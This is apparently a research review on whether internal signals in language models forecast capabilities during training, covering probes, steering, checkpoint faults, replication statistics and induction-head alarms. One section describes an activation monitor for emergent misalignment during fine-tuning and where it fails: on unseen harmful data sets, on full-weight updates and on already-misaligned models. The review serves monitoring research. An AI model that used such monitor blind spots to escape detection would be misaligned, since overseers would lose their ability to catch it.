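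A harder target leaves more room for probe accuracy to change. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tested whether Pythia models could remember which task a prompt had assigned to which name. In the 1.4B model, probe accuracy rose from 0.261 at the first checkpoint to 0.972, while in the 410M model it stayed near chance. This probe can at least distinguish a model that develops the ability from one that doesn't. However, the 1.4B model's accuracy was already above the 0.167 baseline at the first checkpoint, so the date of onset is still unknown.

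### Five exceptions among 48 cells

Xun reports one steering result for each model and checkpoint, or 48 cells in all. In 43 of them, pushing along the probe's direction had no more effect than pushing in random directions. The five exceptions are:

| Model | Step | z |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8B | 1,000 | −2.68 |
| 410M | 2,000 | −2.65 |
| 2.8B | 2,000 | −2.48 |
| 12B | 2,000 | −2.43 |
| 12B | 8,000 | +2.49 |

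If steering had no real effect and the z values followed a normal distribution, each cell would have a 4.6% chance of falling outside the range from −2 to 2. With 48 independent cells, we would expect about two exceptions, with an 89% chance of at least one and a 7% chance of five or more. Keeping the chance of any false alarm across the grid at 5% would require a z threshold of about 3.3, which none of the cells reaches.

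The single positive exception is therefore weak evidence. Even with no real effect, there would be about a 27% chance of at least one value of +2.49 or higher in the grid. By step 16,000, the same model's z was −0.31. Xun reports the exception but draws no conclusion about its timing.

The negative exceptions all come from the first two checkpoints, steps 1,000 and 2,000, where all 12 cells are negative and average −1.39. Those cells aren't independent, since the models saw similar data and answered the same kinds of question. A more cautious test averages each model's first two values and counts each model as one case. All six averages are negative, which would happen by chance 1.6% of the time, or 3.1% if we also count six positive averages.

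So early steering may really have pushed answers in the wrong direction. But this test was not in the plan, and anyone who searches for patterns will find others. At step 32,000, for example, all six values are positive, although none exceeds 1.17. The early pattern is a good hypothesis to test on a new set of runs.

One planned test did find that larger models were harder to steer away from habits they had already learned, with a slope interval from 0.0006 to 0.291. The analysis used 24 combinations of model and task from only six models. If tasks within a model tend to give similar results, the true interval is wider and probably includes zero.

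### Why a readable direction may not steer

Xun may have found no effect partly because the added vector was too small. At the standard strength, the vector has a length of 1, and the largest effect anywhere in the grid was 0.016 logits, which would change the odds between the answer and its strongest rival by about 1.6%. Xun found no response at any strength tested, but even the largest may have been too small.

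Ravulapalli and Chadha used a push half as long as the activation, and it worked late in training. At the final checkpoint of the 1.4B model, steering towards the probe's answer corrected 174 of 271 errors, compared with 21 for a random direction. At step 1,000, it corrected 3 of 324, compared with 5 for a random direction. The 6.9B model also improved. The tasks and layers differ from Xun's, so the size of the push may not be the only reason the results differ.

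Steering can fail because the probe picks the wrong answer or because the model doesn't respond to steering, and their experiment also separates these two causes. At step 8,000, pushing the 1.4B model towards the probe's answer corrected 56 of 298 errors, but pushing it towards the true answer corrected 239. The model already responded to steering, so much of the later improvement could have come from the probe choosing the right answer more often.

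Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, give a more general reason why a probe's direction may do little. For a small push,

effect ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how much the output changes when activations move in that direction. Responsiveness depends on how likely the relevant words already are, since moving the activations rarely promotes words that hardly fit the context. Alignment is whether the change favours the intended words. In the four models tested, the output was sensitive mainly to movement in about 1% of dimensions, and those dimensions varied with the context. Training a probe only on the most influential directions improved the median steering effect by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and reduced detection accuracy by just 3%.

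Even finding the right part of the network doesn't guarantee that intervening there will change the model's output. Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, looked for the layers that determine whether a model writes a plus or a minus in a calculation. In one model, removing a single direction corrected 13 of 14 new errors of one type. In another, Phi-4, the plus-or-minus decision was just as easy to locate, but the same intervention changed almost nothing because about 15 layers contributed to the decision. Failed steering is therefore poor evidence that a model isn't using the information.

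### Duplicate and misplaced checkpoints

Fixing the analysis in advance doesn't help if the checkpoint files are wrong. Xun hashed each checkpoint and required all the hashes in a series to differ. This exposed a public version of the 2.8B model in which files labelled as different training steps contained identical weights. Xun switched to an intact version before running the main analysis, while Ravulapalli and Chadha dropped the 2.8B model.

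This kind of fault can look like a developmental finding. Xun cites a user's report that the files from step 0 to step 6,300 were identical. If real checkpoints followed them, every measure would stay flat and then jump, much as it would if a capability had suddenly appeared.

*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* (2026) traces five generations of the 2.8B files and describes a fault that is harder to spot. In the newest standard version, one set of files contains the weights of a different model, which was meant to be trained on deduplicated data, at the matching steps. Those files all differ from one another, so a search for duplicates within the series would miss the fault, but comparing hashes between the two models would reveal it. The audit also found signs that the supposedly deduplicated training data contained duplicates.

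Wang and colleagues found another fault that a duplicate check would miss. The file for step 116,000 of the 1B model comes from a different run. They identified it because the weights at steps 115,000 and 117,000 were close to each other but not to those at step 116,000. Xun's grid doesn't include that step, but the file would distort any analysis of changes between neighbouring checkpoints that used it. Measuring the distance between successive checkpoints is an additional test that takes little compute.

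### A good plan with too few points

A plan can stop a researcher from trying many analyses and reporting the best one, but it can't increase the information that six models provide. With the same uncertainty, the scale slope would have had to be about 0.84 for its interval to exclude zero. For a slope of 0.24, excluding zero would take about 12 times as many models, or more than 70, across the same range of sizes.

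The OLMo-2 replication had the same problem, and here the plan handled it well. The replication covered only two model sizes, and a rule set in advance limited the verdict to "weak" at best when there were fewer than three. As with Pythia, the probe worked from the first checkpoint and steering had no clear effect. But almost any language model would probably give those results when the probe's target is easy and the steering is mild.

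Ravulapalli and Chadha had a similar experience with a planned test on predicting the output of computer programs. The plan called for at least 40 errors per model, but the models made only 7 to 12. The formal result was negative, and they rightly call the test underpowered instead of treating the result as evidence that the effect is absent.

By contrast, Agarwal and colleagues could test their predictions on 2,253 new cases because they only had to give finished models more problems. Of their 29 planned checks, 23 passed, and they reported all six failures. A study of training can't get new cases as easily, because more questions make each checkpoint's score more precise but don't add another training run.

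Before freezing a design, researchers can check whether it is too small by running simulated data with a known trend through the decision rules and counting how often the verdict is right. They can also work out how many cases each verdict requires. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) counts how many pairs of training runs agree within a fixed tolerance. It calls a result reliable if at least 92 of 96 pairs agree, but with only 32 pairs, all of them must agree. A similar calculation for Xun's vote would have shown that it could easily end in a tie even when the trend was real.

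## Repeating the training run: how many independent cases there are

A study of training gets new cases mainly by training more models, so we need to know how many separate runs a result is based on. Neuroscientists have a similar problem, because they may record hundreds of neurons over hundreds of trials but in only a few sessions, and much of what they measure drifts slowly during a session. A session corresponds to a training run, a trial to a checkpoint, and a neuron to an internal signal.

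### Neurons that follow the price of Bitcoin

Many studies have reported "action-value neurons" in the striatum, a region deep in the brain. The firing rate of such a neuron is supposed to reflect how much reward an animal expects from one action. To find these neurons, researchers let an animal choose repeatedly between two actions and use its choices to estimate how much it values each action on each trial. They then regress each neuron's activity on both estimates and classify it as an action-value neuron if it is significantly related to exactly one of them.

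Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, tried this method on simulated neurons. It identified 42% of the neurons that encoded an action value. It also identified 42% of neurons whose firing rates were random walks unrelated to the task, when chance alone would give just under 10%. In real recordings from unrelated experiments, it identified 36% of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% of those from the auditory cortex of anaesthetized rats. Doubling the length of the task did not reduce the false alarms.

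Their remedy is to require that an action-value neuron be more closely related to the values from its own session than to values from other sessions. This brought the share of random-walk neurons misclassified as action-value neurons back to the chance rate of about 10%, but it also reduced the detection of genuine ones from 42% to 29%. In earlier recordings from rats, the same test cut the share of neurons classified as action-value neurons from 32% to 3.6%, with about 2% expected by chance at the stricter threshold used there. A later paper, *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (2021), defends the existence of such signals but agrees that slow drift makes them hard to demonstrate.

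*Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price* (Meijer, 2021) tested an implausible link. Of 40,010 neurons recorded in 58 mice, 70.5% correlated significantly with the price of Bitcoin at the time of the recording, while only 4.9% correlated with a list of random numbers. A Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter in proportion to the number of tests, still left 34.7%, because it doesn't correct for the error in each test. Shuffling the prices in time left 41.5%.

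When Meijer instead compared each neuron with 1,000 stretches of the Bitcoin price from other dates, 5.6% of neurons were significant, close to the intended 5%. Other price curves are freely available, but each additional curve for a capability monitor requires another training run.

*Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (Harris, 2020) compared ten possible solutions. The simulations had ten slowly drifting neurons, 200 trials and a behavioural variable unrelated to the neurons. The variable switched between two values in one version and drifted as the neurons did in the other. The table shows how often some of the methods wrongly found a link.

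| Method | Switching variable | Drifting variable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression test | 100% | 100% |
| Predicting randomly chosen held-out trials | 100% | 100% |
| Predicting held-out blocks of trials | 54% | 92% |
| Predicting later blocks from earlier ones | 1% | 61% |
| Sliding one series along the other | 2.7% | 2.9% |

Held-out trials and held-out checkpoints give little protection because a slow drift continues through both. The sliding test, which is essentially the one Yuan and Shou describe, works if one series is stationary, but it needs far more than eight checkpoints.

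Like Johansen, Harris distinguishes a relationship across repetitions of an experiment from one across time points, and counts only the first as a correlation. By this definition, a single training run is one observation, however many checkpoints it has. Drawing a conclusion from one run requires a further assumption, such as stationarity.

### When every run repeats the same trend

Repeating a run doesn't remove a trend that every run shares. Dwyer (2026), in *A Quantitative Experimental Repeated Measures Study of Training Dynamics*, trained a language model with 4.26 million weights six times, changing only the random seed. On average, validation loss fell from 8.36 to 2.80 over the first 4 million tokens, then rose to 3.90 by 20 million. The six runs followed nearly the same curve, and the standard deviation of their final losses was only 0.036.

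Suppose an internal measure also fell until about 4 million tokens and then rose, for reasons unrelated to validation loss. Its level correlation with the loss would probably be strongly positive in all six runs. A sign test, which counts only the direction of each run's result, would then be significant (p = 0.031).

The correlation would be reliably positive, but only because of the shared trend. More runs with the same schedule would repeat that trend, as the 90 fine-tuning runs may have.

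### Pairing a signal with another run's scores

A better test is whether a run's signal matches that run's scores more closely than it matches other runs' scores. Harris calls the neuroscience version session permutation. For a monitor, researchers would train several models that differ only in their seeds and measure the signal and the score at the same checkpoints in each. They would correlate each run's signal with its own score and average the correlations across runs. Then they would reassign the score curves among the runs in every possible way and calculate the average correlation for each assignment. The p-value is the share of assignments, including the original, whose average is at least as high as the original's.

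Unlike shuffling the checkpoints within a run, this keeps each curve whole and so preserves the dependence between neighbouring checkpoints.

In an invented example, four runs have eight checkpoints each. The signal rises by 3 units and the score by 5 percentage points from each checkpoint to the next, except for one interval per run in which neither changes. That interval is between checkpoints 1 and 2 in run A, 3 and 4 in run B, 5 and 6 in run C, and 7 and 8 in run D. The table gives the level correlation for every pairing.

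| | Score A | Score B | Score C | Score D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal A | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.975 | 0.979 |
| Signal B | 0.983 | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.975 |
| Signal C | 0.975 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Signal D | 0.979 | 0.975 | 0.983 | 1.000 |

Even the wrong pairs correlate at 0.97 or more, so a correlation of 0.97 within each run would be no evidence for the monitor. The true pairs have an average correlation of 1, and the best of the 23 other assignments averages 0.991. The true assignment therefore ranks first of 24, which gives a p-value of 1/24, or 0.042. The difference between the averages is tiny, but the test depends only on their order.

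With so few runs, one mismatch can change the conclusion. If signal C had stalled when score D did, and signal D when score C did, the true pairs would average 0.991. One other assignment would have a higher average and another would tie, so the p-value would be 3/24, or 0.125.

Correlating the changes between checkpoints would separate the pairs more clearly. The true pairs would still have a correlation of 1, but every wrong pair would have −0.17. The p-value would stay the same in this noise-free example, but with noisy measurements the larger difference would make the true assignment more likely to rank first. Researchers should decide in advance whether to correlate levels or changes.

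The step counter did as well as the signal in many of the earlier tests, but it fails this one. It is identical in every run, so all 24 assignments give the same average and the p-value is 1. The learning rate fails for the same reason if all the runs use the same schedule.

### How few runs are enough

With m runs there are m! possible assignments, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/m!. With three runs, the p-value can't fall below 0.17, however closely the signal follows the score. With four, it can reach 0.042 if the researchers predicted a positive link in advance, or 0.083 if it is doubled to allow for a link in either direction. Harris recommends at least five sessions, and the minimum with five is 0.008.

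A stricter requirement can provide stronger evidence from the same runs. Instead of asking only for the highest average, it asks every score curve to correlate better with its own run's signal than with any other run's. Take three runs and hold their signals fixed. If the scores are unrelated to the signals, each score curve is a fresh draw from the same distribution. It has some probability p₁ of fitting signal 1 best, p₂ of fitting signal 2 best and p₃ of fitting signal 3 best. The chance that all three curves choose their own run is

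p₁ × p₂ × p₃ ≤ (1/3)³ = 1/27 ≈ 0.037

because the three probabilities add up to at most 1, and their product is largest when they are equal. For m runs the limit is 1/mᵐ. In the four-run example, every curve fits its own run best, so the p-value falls from 0.042 to 1/256, or 0.004.

Researchers would have to decide beforehand whether to pick a signal for each run's scores or scores for each run's signal. Accepting a match in either direction would double the p-value, and three runs would no longer be enough. If the requirement isn't met, they can still report the ordinary re-pairing p-value.

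| Runs | Highest average | Every score fits its own run best | Two-sided sign test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.037 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.042 | 0.004 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.0003 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 0.00002 | 0.031 |

The sign test, like the sign-flip test, needs six runs to reach a two-sided p-value below 0.05, or five if the direction is fixed in advance. It is the weaker safeguard here because it doesn't compare one run with another.

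### Runs that are not interchangeable

Re-pairing requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that before training, every ordering of their results was equally likely. Runs that differ only in their seeds meet this condition. The stricter requirement is that the runs also be independent.

Runs of different sizes are not exchangeable. Suppose two small models have low signals and learn late, while two large ones have high signals and learn early. If curves were swapped between sizes, the true pairs would match better than the swapped ones even if the signal reflected only size. Swapping curves only between models of the same size avoids this, but leaves 2! × 2! = 4 assignments and a smallest possible p-value of 0.25. Three seeds at each of two sizes would give 3! × 3! = 36 assignments and a minimum of 0.028. One run at each of six sizes would allow no swaps.

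A signal can pass the test without being specific to the capability. Harris describes an animal whose performance and recording quality both decline over successive sessions. Performance and neural activity would then be linked across sessions, although neither affects the other. In training, an unlucky seed might slow all learning in one run, delaying both the signal and the score. The test would correctly find a link, but the signal might measure only general progress, which the training loss already shows.

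Researchers might therefore want to control for the loss, but re-pairing can't do this directly. The loss in a run is related to both its signal and its score, so moving the score to another run separates it from the loss as well as from the signal. Harris describes an approximate alternative for several sessions. Applied to a monitor, this would mean removing from one run's score whatever the losses of that run and a second run can explain, then comparing how well the remainder fits each run's signal. Averaging the difference in fit over all the other runs gives one number for each run, and a t-test checks whether those numbers are zero on average. The t-test needs their distribution to be roughly symmetric, which is hard to check with four or five runs.

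The runs must also differ enough from one another for the test to work. At 4 million tokens, the standard deviation of the loss across Dwyer's six runs was only 0.017, although the loss had fallen by more than 5 since the start. Even a monitor that tracked the loss well could miss such small differences, especially if its readings were noisy. A capability that appears at very different steps depending on the seed would be a better test.

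If researchers can randomize something during training, a single run may be enough. Harris found that the most reliable method was for the experimenter to generate one of the two series at random. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* explains why this works even when a neuron drops out halfway through a recording. Researchers compare the neural activity with the sequence of conditions they used, then with many other sequences drawn by the same random rule. The dropout is as likely to match the sequence they used as any of the others.

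A developer could use this method by choosing at random which stretches of training contain extra arithmetic problems. If the signal followed the actual schedule more closely than it followed 95% of the redrawn schedules, that would be evidence that arithmetic data affects the signal. It would not establish whether the signal anticipates arithmetic ability.

### Checkpoints, heads and pairs are not runs

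Pseudoreplication means treating repeated measurements of one case as separate cases. It can be hard to spot in studies of training because "run" may refer to an analysis rather than a training run. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* describes 30 "mechanistic-interpretability runs", which are analyses of ten checkpoints from each of three models. There were only three training runs, and they differed in architecture, training data or both, so none repeated another.

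As evidence for an early signal, the paper reports that a measure of how many dimensions an attention head's output uses rose before the head became an induction head, in all ten heads examined. If the heads were independent, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.002. But the ten heads came from only three training runs. Heads in the same model train on the same data at the same learning rate, so one change in the whole network could affect many of them. If each run counts as one case, the smallest possible p-value is 0.25.

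The comparison between models has the same weakness. Attention sinks spread abruptly in OLMo 1B but gradually in OLMoE, a model trained on similar data that uses only some of its weights for each token. The paper attributes the difference to architecture. That may be right, but with one run of each model, nobody can tell how much the speed of the spread would vary between seeds of the same architecture.

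Resampling checkpoints doesn't add runs either. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, trained small transformers on an artificial language and tested whether changes in a model's internal states matched changes in its performance. For each model, they drew 12 checkpoints at random, calculated the association and repeated this 1,000 times. The 1,000 results show how much the association depends on the choice of checkpoints, but not how much it would change if the model were trained again.

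Yang and colleagues did repeat the training for another finding, that the models' internal states resembled brain activity in people learning the same language. They trained each kind of model with ten seeds.

| Training objective | Runs with a significant match to brain activity |
|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 10 of 10 |
| Judge grammar, with correct answers supplied | 4 of 10 |
| Judge grammar, with rewards | 0 of 10 |

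A single run would have given the right impression of the first and last objectives, but the result for the middle objective would have depended on the seed. In the main analysis, the match for the middle objective was stronger in the second layer than in the first. Across the ten seeds, the match persisted in the first layer but was much weaker in the second.

Comparing runs in pairs can also make ten runs look like more than ten cases. Yang and colleagues measured how similar the brain maps were for all 45 pairs of runs, but each run appears in nine pairs. They calculated the uncertainty by leaving out one run at a time, which treats the ten runs as the cases.

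Dwyer makes the same distinction. The six runs had 21 checkpoints each, or 126 observations, but Dwyer treated the seed as the unit of replication. The checkpoints helped describe how the loss changed during training, but there were only six cases to support a claim about what another seed would do.

### The runs behind 468 checkpoints

A monitor for emergent misalignment shows how much these counts can matter. Emergent misalignment happens when fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to detect it from a model's activations.

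They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. Before fine-tuning, they gave the model instructions that expressed each trait and instructions that contradicted it. The average difference between the resulting activations gave a direction for that trait. At every checkpoint, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction.

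For each model, they fitted a rule that predicts the share of misaligned answers from these seven numbers. They called a checkpoint dangerous if another language model judged more than 6% of its answers to be misaligned. They used 48 runs on four data sets for fitting and 468 checkpoints from three other data sets for testing. The best version of the monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 5 of the 251 safe ones.

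The 468 checkpoints came from 36 runs, with three seeds for each combination of four models and three data sets. The 24 runs that became dangerous all used one of two data sets of harmful advice, and the 12 safe runs all used a data set of number sequences. Although the test has many checkpoints and a reasonable number of runs, it has only three data sets, and knowing which one a run used would be enough to tell whether it became dangerous.

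The safe runs are still useful because they help identify rules that rely only on time. In the runs that became dangerous, about nine of the 13 checkpoints were dangerous. A rule that flagged the last nine checkpoints of every run would therefore raise 108 false alarms in the 12 safe runs, where the monitor raised none. The monitor's five false alarms all came from the 95 safe checkpoints in runs that later became dangerous. Its false alarm rate on those checkpoints was about 5%, compared with 2% across all safe checkpoints.

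Nghiem and colleagues calculated their uncertainty by resampling whole runs. Resampling this way matters most for a simpler, linear version of the monitor, which missed 36 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (16.6%). Treating those checkpoints as independent would give a 95% interval of about 12% to 22%, while resampling runs gives 5.8% to 29.6%, more than twice as wide. Even the wider interval may be too narrow for a claim about new data, because it treats three seeds of one model on one data set as unrelated cases.

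They also ran a more closely matched comparison using advice about extreme sports. Each question had a dangerous answer and a harmless one, and they fine-tuned separate copies of each model on the two sets of answers. Over these 24 runs, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms at 0.9% of safe ones. This is better evidence that the monitor responds to harmful content, because the paired runs used the same questions and training settings.

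The monitor detects dangerous runs but gives little early warning. Among the 24 dangerous runs in the main test, it fired before the model crossed the 6% threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. Developers could still save money by using its alarms to decide when to run a full behavioural test.

### What a held-out success can show

Most model configurations are trained only once, but PolyPythias adds nine more training runs, each with a different seed, for each of five small Pythia models with between 14 and 410 million weights. With ten runs of each size, the re-pairing test has more than 3.6 million assignments, so the number of runs no longer limits the p-value. Researchers can test a random sample of the assignments instead of all of them. However, these models are too small to have many of the capabilities that a safety monitor would need to detect.

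Running more seeds also doesn't show whether a monitor works under different conditions. The table ranks five kinds of held-out test, roughly from weakest to strongest, and lists a simpler explanation that each may not rule out.

| What is new in the test | What success shows | What might also succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The monitor can fill gaps within a run | A smooth curve through neighbouring checkpoints |
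| Seed | It tolerates new starting weights or a new data order | A fixed step, if every seed learns at about the same time |
| Data set | It doesn't depend on particular training examples | A measure of how far training has moved the model |
| Model size | It works at another scale | A fixed token count, if the sizes share a timetable |
| Training recipe | It works when the timetable or method changes | A measure of general progress, such as the loss |

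The order is only approximate because the difficulty of a test depends on how much changes between runs. In Pythia, a new size is a less demanding test than it sounds, because the models all saw the same data in the same order. Howe found that a token count from one model could date the same event in the others. New seeds would be a harder test for a capability whose timing varies widely between seeds. A new recipe ranks highest because it can change when the capability appears, which helps show whether a monitor tracks the capability or only the progress of training. If a lower learning rate delays a capability by 20,000 steps, a useful monitor's signal should come correspondingly later.

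The same caution applies to data sets. Nghiem and colleagues' main test used new data, but both of the dangerous sets contained harmful advice, as did the medical set used to fit the monitor. In a further analysis, they added more data sets to the fitting data and then withheld all three sets of harmful advice. The monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also withheld the extreme-sports data, it missed 68.0%. The monitor's success on an unseen data set therefore depended heavily on fitting it to enough examples of dangerous fine-tuning.

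Results on new models were mixed. A monitor fitted to models with 7 to 9 billion weights worked well on Phi-4, which has 14 billion, but its usual version missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model. After it was refitted on the Qwen model's own runs, it missed 16.4% of them. Refitting is useful to a developer who can do calibration runs, but the result no longer shows how well the monitor works on a model it wasn't fitted to.

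The original runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest fixed. When Nghiem and colleagues updated all the weights instead, the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints, even though the models were familiar. It still ranked the checkpoints well by danger, but the activations moved as far in 10 steps as they had in about 60 with LoRA, so the old threshold no longer worked. The monitor also failed to detect danger in models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, and refitting did not make it reliable.

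## Forecasts tested on unseen runs: induction heads

Nghiem and colleagues' monitor worked on many unseen runs, but its median lead was zero. Howe tried something harder: to forecast the step at which each new run would acquire a capability, and to issue no forecast for runs that never would. The capability is the ability to continue a repeated pattern. It is a favourable case because researchers already know which parts of a network do this and which part usually forms first.

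### Two heads that continue a pattern

A transformer's attention heads carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies induction heads, which complete repeated sequences. If "a b" appeared earlier and the text reaches "a" again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "b" next.

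An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer. *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) traces the process for the sequence "a b c a b". A previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and adds that token's identity to the current position, so the position of "c" also holds the information "preceded by b". At the final "b", the induction head attends to the position with that information and copies its token, "c", to the output. The circuit works regardless of what the tokens mean, so researchers can test for it with random tokens.

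The test input is a random sequence of tokens followed by an exact repeat. A head's prefix-matching score is its average attention from each token in the repeat to the token that came after its first occurrence. Its previous-token score is its average attention from each token to the one immediately before it. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and over the same period the models became much better at using long contexts. One-layer models showed neither change, because they had no earlier layer to hold a previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues warn that the shared timing is weaker evidence in their large models, which had only 15 checkpoints each. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a head could see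 each token's predecessor directly, one-layer models improved too. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated nearly all of the benefit of long contexts.

The previous-token head is a working part of this circuit. Fittschen and colleagues copied parts of a trained model into an otherwise random one, trained the result and measured how much of the trained model's advantage it kept. The first layer alone kept 14%. Adding two previous-token heads raised this to 64%, and adding four induction heads as well raised it to 79%. The first layer with six randomly chosen heads kept 37%. A previous-token head is therefore much more plausible as a precursor than the early collapse of RankMe, which happens whatever the model goes on to learn.

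### Thirty runs at one setting

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds. The training text was an artificial language in which each token's probability depended on the token before it. Stretches of text also repeated at varying distances, so a model couldn't succeed by always copying from a fixed number of positions back.

A run counted as having acquired the capability when its copy advantage was at least 2 nats at two consecutive evaluations. Copy advantage measures how much better the model predicts random tokens when they are repeated. A gain of 2 nats in log-probability makes the correct token about seven times as likely. The alarm went off when a previous-token score in the first layer first reached 0.10.

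The 30 runs acquired copying between steps 5,650 and 7,400. In every run, the alarm came 825 to 1,125 steps before that. The median lead was 975 steps, or about 15% of the training up to that point. Runs with earlier alarms also tended to acquire copying earlier, with a Spearman correlation of 0.977.

A fixed date is still the baseline to beat. A forecast of step 6,525, give or take 875 steps, would have covered all 30 runs, and a developer could issue it for the next run before training began. The alarm narrows the uncertainty from 1,750 steps to 300, but only after most of the wait is over. Unlike a fixed date, though, it gives information about individual seeds.

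Howe also tried a rule based on training loss, choosing the threshold in hindsight to give the rule its best chance. Ranking the runs by the step at which loss fell below 2.077 worked exactly as well, at 0.977. But the rule's median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run it fired 25 steps late.

### A good ranking with no warning

A signal can rank runs well even if it always arrives too late. *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) gives an example from grokking, the delayed switch from memorizing to generalizing that Cullen and colleagues studied. The proposed early signal, ILDR, compares the distance between classes in a model's activations with the spread within each class. The alternative signal is a fall in the overall size of the weights. The table gives the step at which each signal fired and the step at which accuracy on new examples passed 95%.

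| Seed | ILDR fires | Accuracy passes 95% | Weight signal fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,800 | 5,300 | 5,500 |
| 1 | 4,400 | 5,400 | 5,700 |
| 2 | 4,600 | 5,900 | 6,800 |
| 3 | 3,900 | 4,700 | 5,200 |
| 42 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 5,300 |
| 123 | 4,100 | 5,200 | 5,600 |
| 777 | 3,900 | 5,100 | 5,600 |
| 9999 | 3,500 | 4,200 | 4,700 |

ILDR leads by 950 steps on average, while the weight signal is late in every run. Yet the weight signal ranks the eight runs slightly better, with a Spearman correlation of 0.92 against 0.89 for ILDR. Anyone who judged the two by ranking alone would choose the one that never gives a warning. Lead time alone is no better as a guide, as RankMe's 49,000-step lead in Pythia showed. (All eight runs acquired the ability, so they also say nothing about false alarms.)

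A high rank correlation follows almost automatically when the gap between alarm and event is stable. Write the event's step as the alarm's step plus a gap. If the gap is unrelated to when the alarm fires, the ordinary correlation between alarm and event is

r = s / √(s² + g²)

where s is the standard deviation of the alarm steps and g that of the gaps. The ranges in Howe's 30 runs suggest an s of about 420 steps and a g of about 75, which gives 0.98. Two runs can only finish in the wrong order if their alarms were less than 300 steps apart. Once we know that the gaps are narrow compared with the spread of dates, a correlation of 0.977 is hardly a further finding.

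The test also does not show that the alarm is specific to copying. The loss rule ranked the runs equally well, as we would expect if some seeds were slower at everything. The loss rule's lead is probably so short because copying lowers the loss on repeated text, so the model crosses the best-ranking threshold as it starts to copy. A tougher comparison would use a higher loss threshold that runs cross about 975 steps before the event. If that threshold still ranked the runs at 0.95, the previous-token head would have little advantage.

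### Turning an alarm into an interval

A forecast needs a range as well as a date. Howe used split-conformal prediction, which sets the range from past errors without assuming a particular distribution for them. For each of the first 15 runs, used for calibration, Howe calculated how far the forecast (the alarm step plus 975) was from the actual date. If a new run is comparable with these 15, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 16. The chance that it exceeds the largest of the 15 calibration errors is therefore at most 1 in 16, or about 6%. The standard procedure uses that largest error as the margin when the target is 90% coverage and there are 15 calibration runs.

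The resulting intervals were 300 steps wide and covered all 15 remaining runs. This test was not fully independent, because 975 is the median gap over all 30 runs, and Howe acknowledges that the calibration test was not blind. The guarantee applies only to runs exchangeable with the calibration runs, so it does not hold when the model, the data or the learning rate changes.

### Runs that could never learn to copy

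To count false alarms, Howe built 15 negative runs, and the alarm went off in none of them. Ten used the same language without any repetition, so copying never helped. The other five used a one-layer model, which cannot form the circuit.

In the ten runs without repetition, scores for previous-token heads never rose above 0.061. Howe had predicted that these heads would form anyway and set off false alarms. But when each token depends only on the one before it, a model can learn the language from the current token alone and does not need a head that looks further back.

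Based on that explanation, Howe designed a second language to make the alarm fire falsely. In this language, the next token also depended on the token before the current one, so a previous-token head was useful even when nothing repeated. Copying could not form in 10 runs on this language, and the alarm fired falsely in all 10, between steps 650 and 4,400.

The remedy was a combined alarm that fires only if the previous-token score and a graded measure of behaviour are both above their thresholds at the same evaluation. It raised no false alarms in the 10 blocked runs. In 10 runs that could learn to copy, it gave a median of 1,900 steps' warning and ranked the runs perfectly. The behavioural measure alone was unreliable, firing prematurely in two of those 10 runs.

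It is less clear which half of the combined alarm determines its timing. In the second language, previous-token heads form early because they help predict the text, so the behavioural measure is probably the last condition met and sets the date. If so, the internal signal mainly filters out false alarms, and an early change in behaviour predicts a later one. In the first language, however, the previous-token head provided the timing, and the early behavioural rise was almost uncorrelated with the date of acquisition (−0.03).

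Across all the experiments there were 33 negative runs, and the combined alarm fired in none of them. This does not mean that the false alarm rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in 33 independent runs is (1 − p)³³. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/33) ≈ 0.087

so the results are compatible, at one-sided 95% confidence, with a rate of nearly 9%. For the 10 blocked runs in the second language alone, the limit is 26%. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 negative runs without a false alarm, and showing that it is below 1% would take 299.

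These limits apply only to more runs of the same kinds. After the first 15 negative runs, the same calculation would have put the simple alarm's false alarm rate below 18%, but in the next kind of negative run the rate was 100%. A developer who wants to rely on a low rate needs to think about what else could make the signal appear, and build runs that include those other causes.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found conditions that could supply harder test cases. They trained 60 models on text in which they controlled how often tokens recurred and how reliably the same token followed. When the same token followed only 10% of the time, induction heads never formed, however often tokens recurred. Runs like these would test the alarm closer to the boundary than runs on text with no repetition, because their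 text does repeat, but too inconsistently for induction heads to form.

### Blind tests and a broken rule

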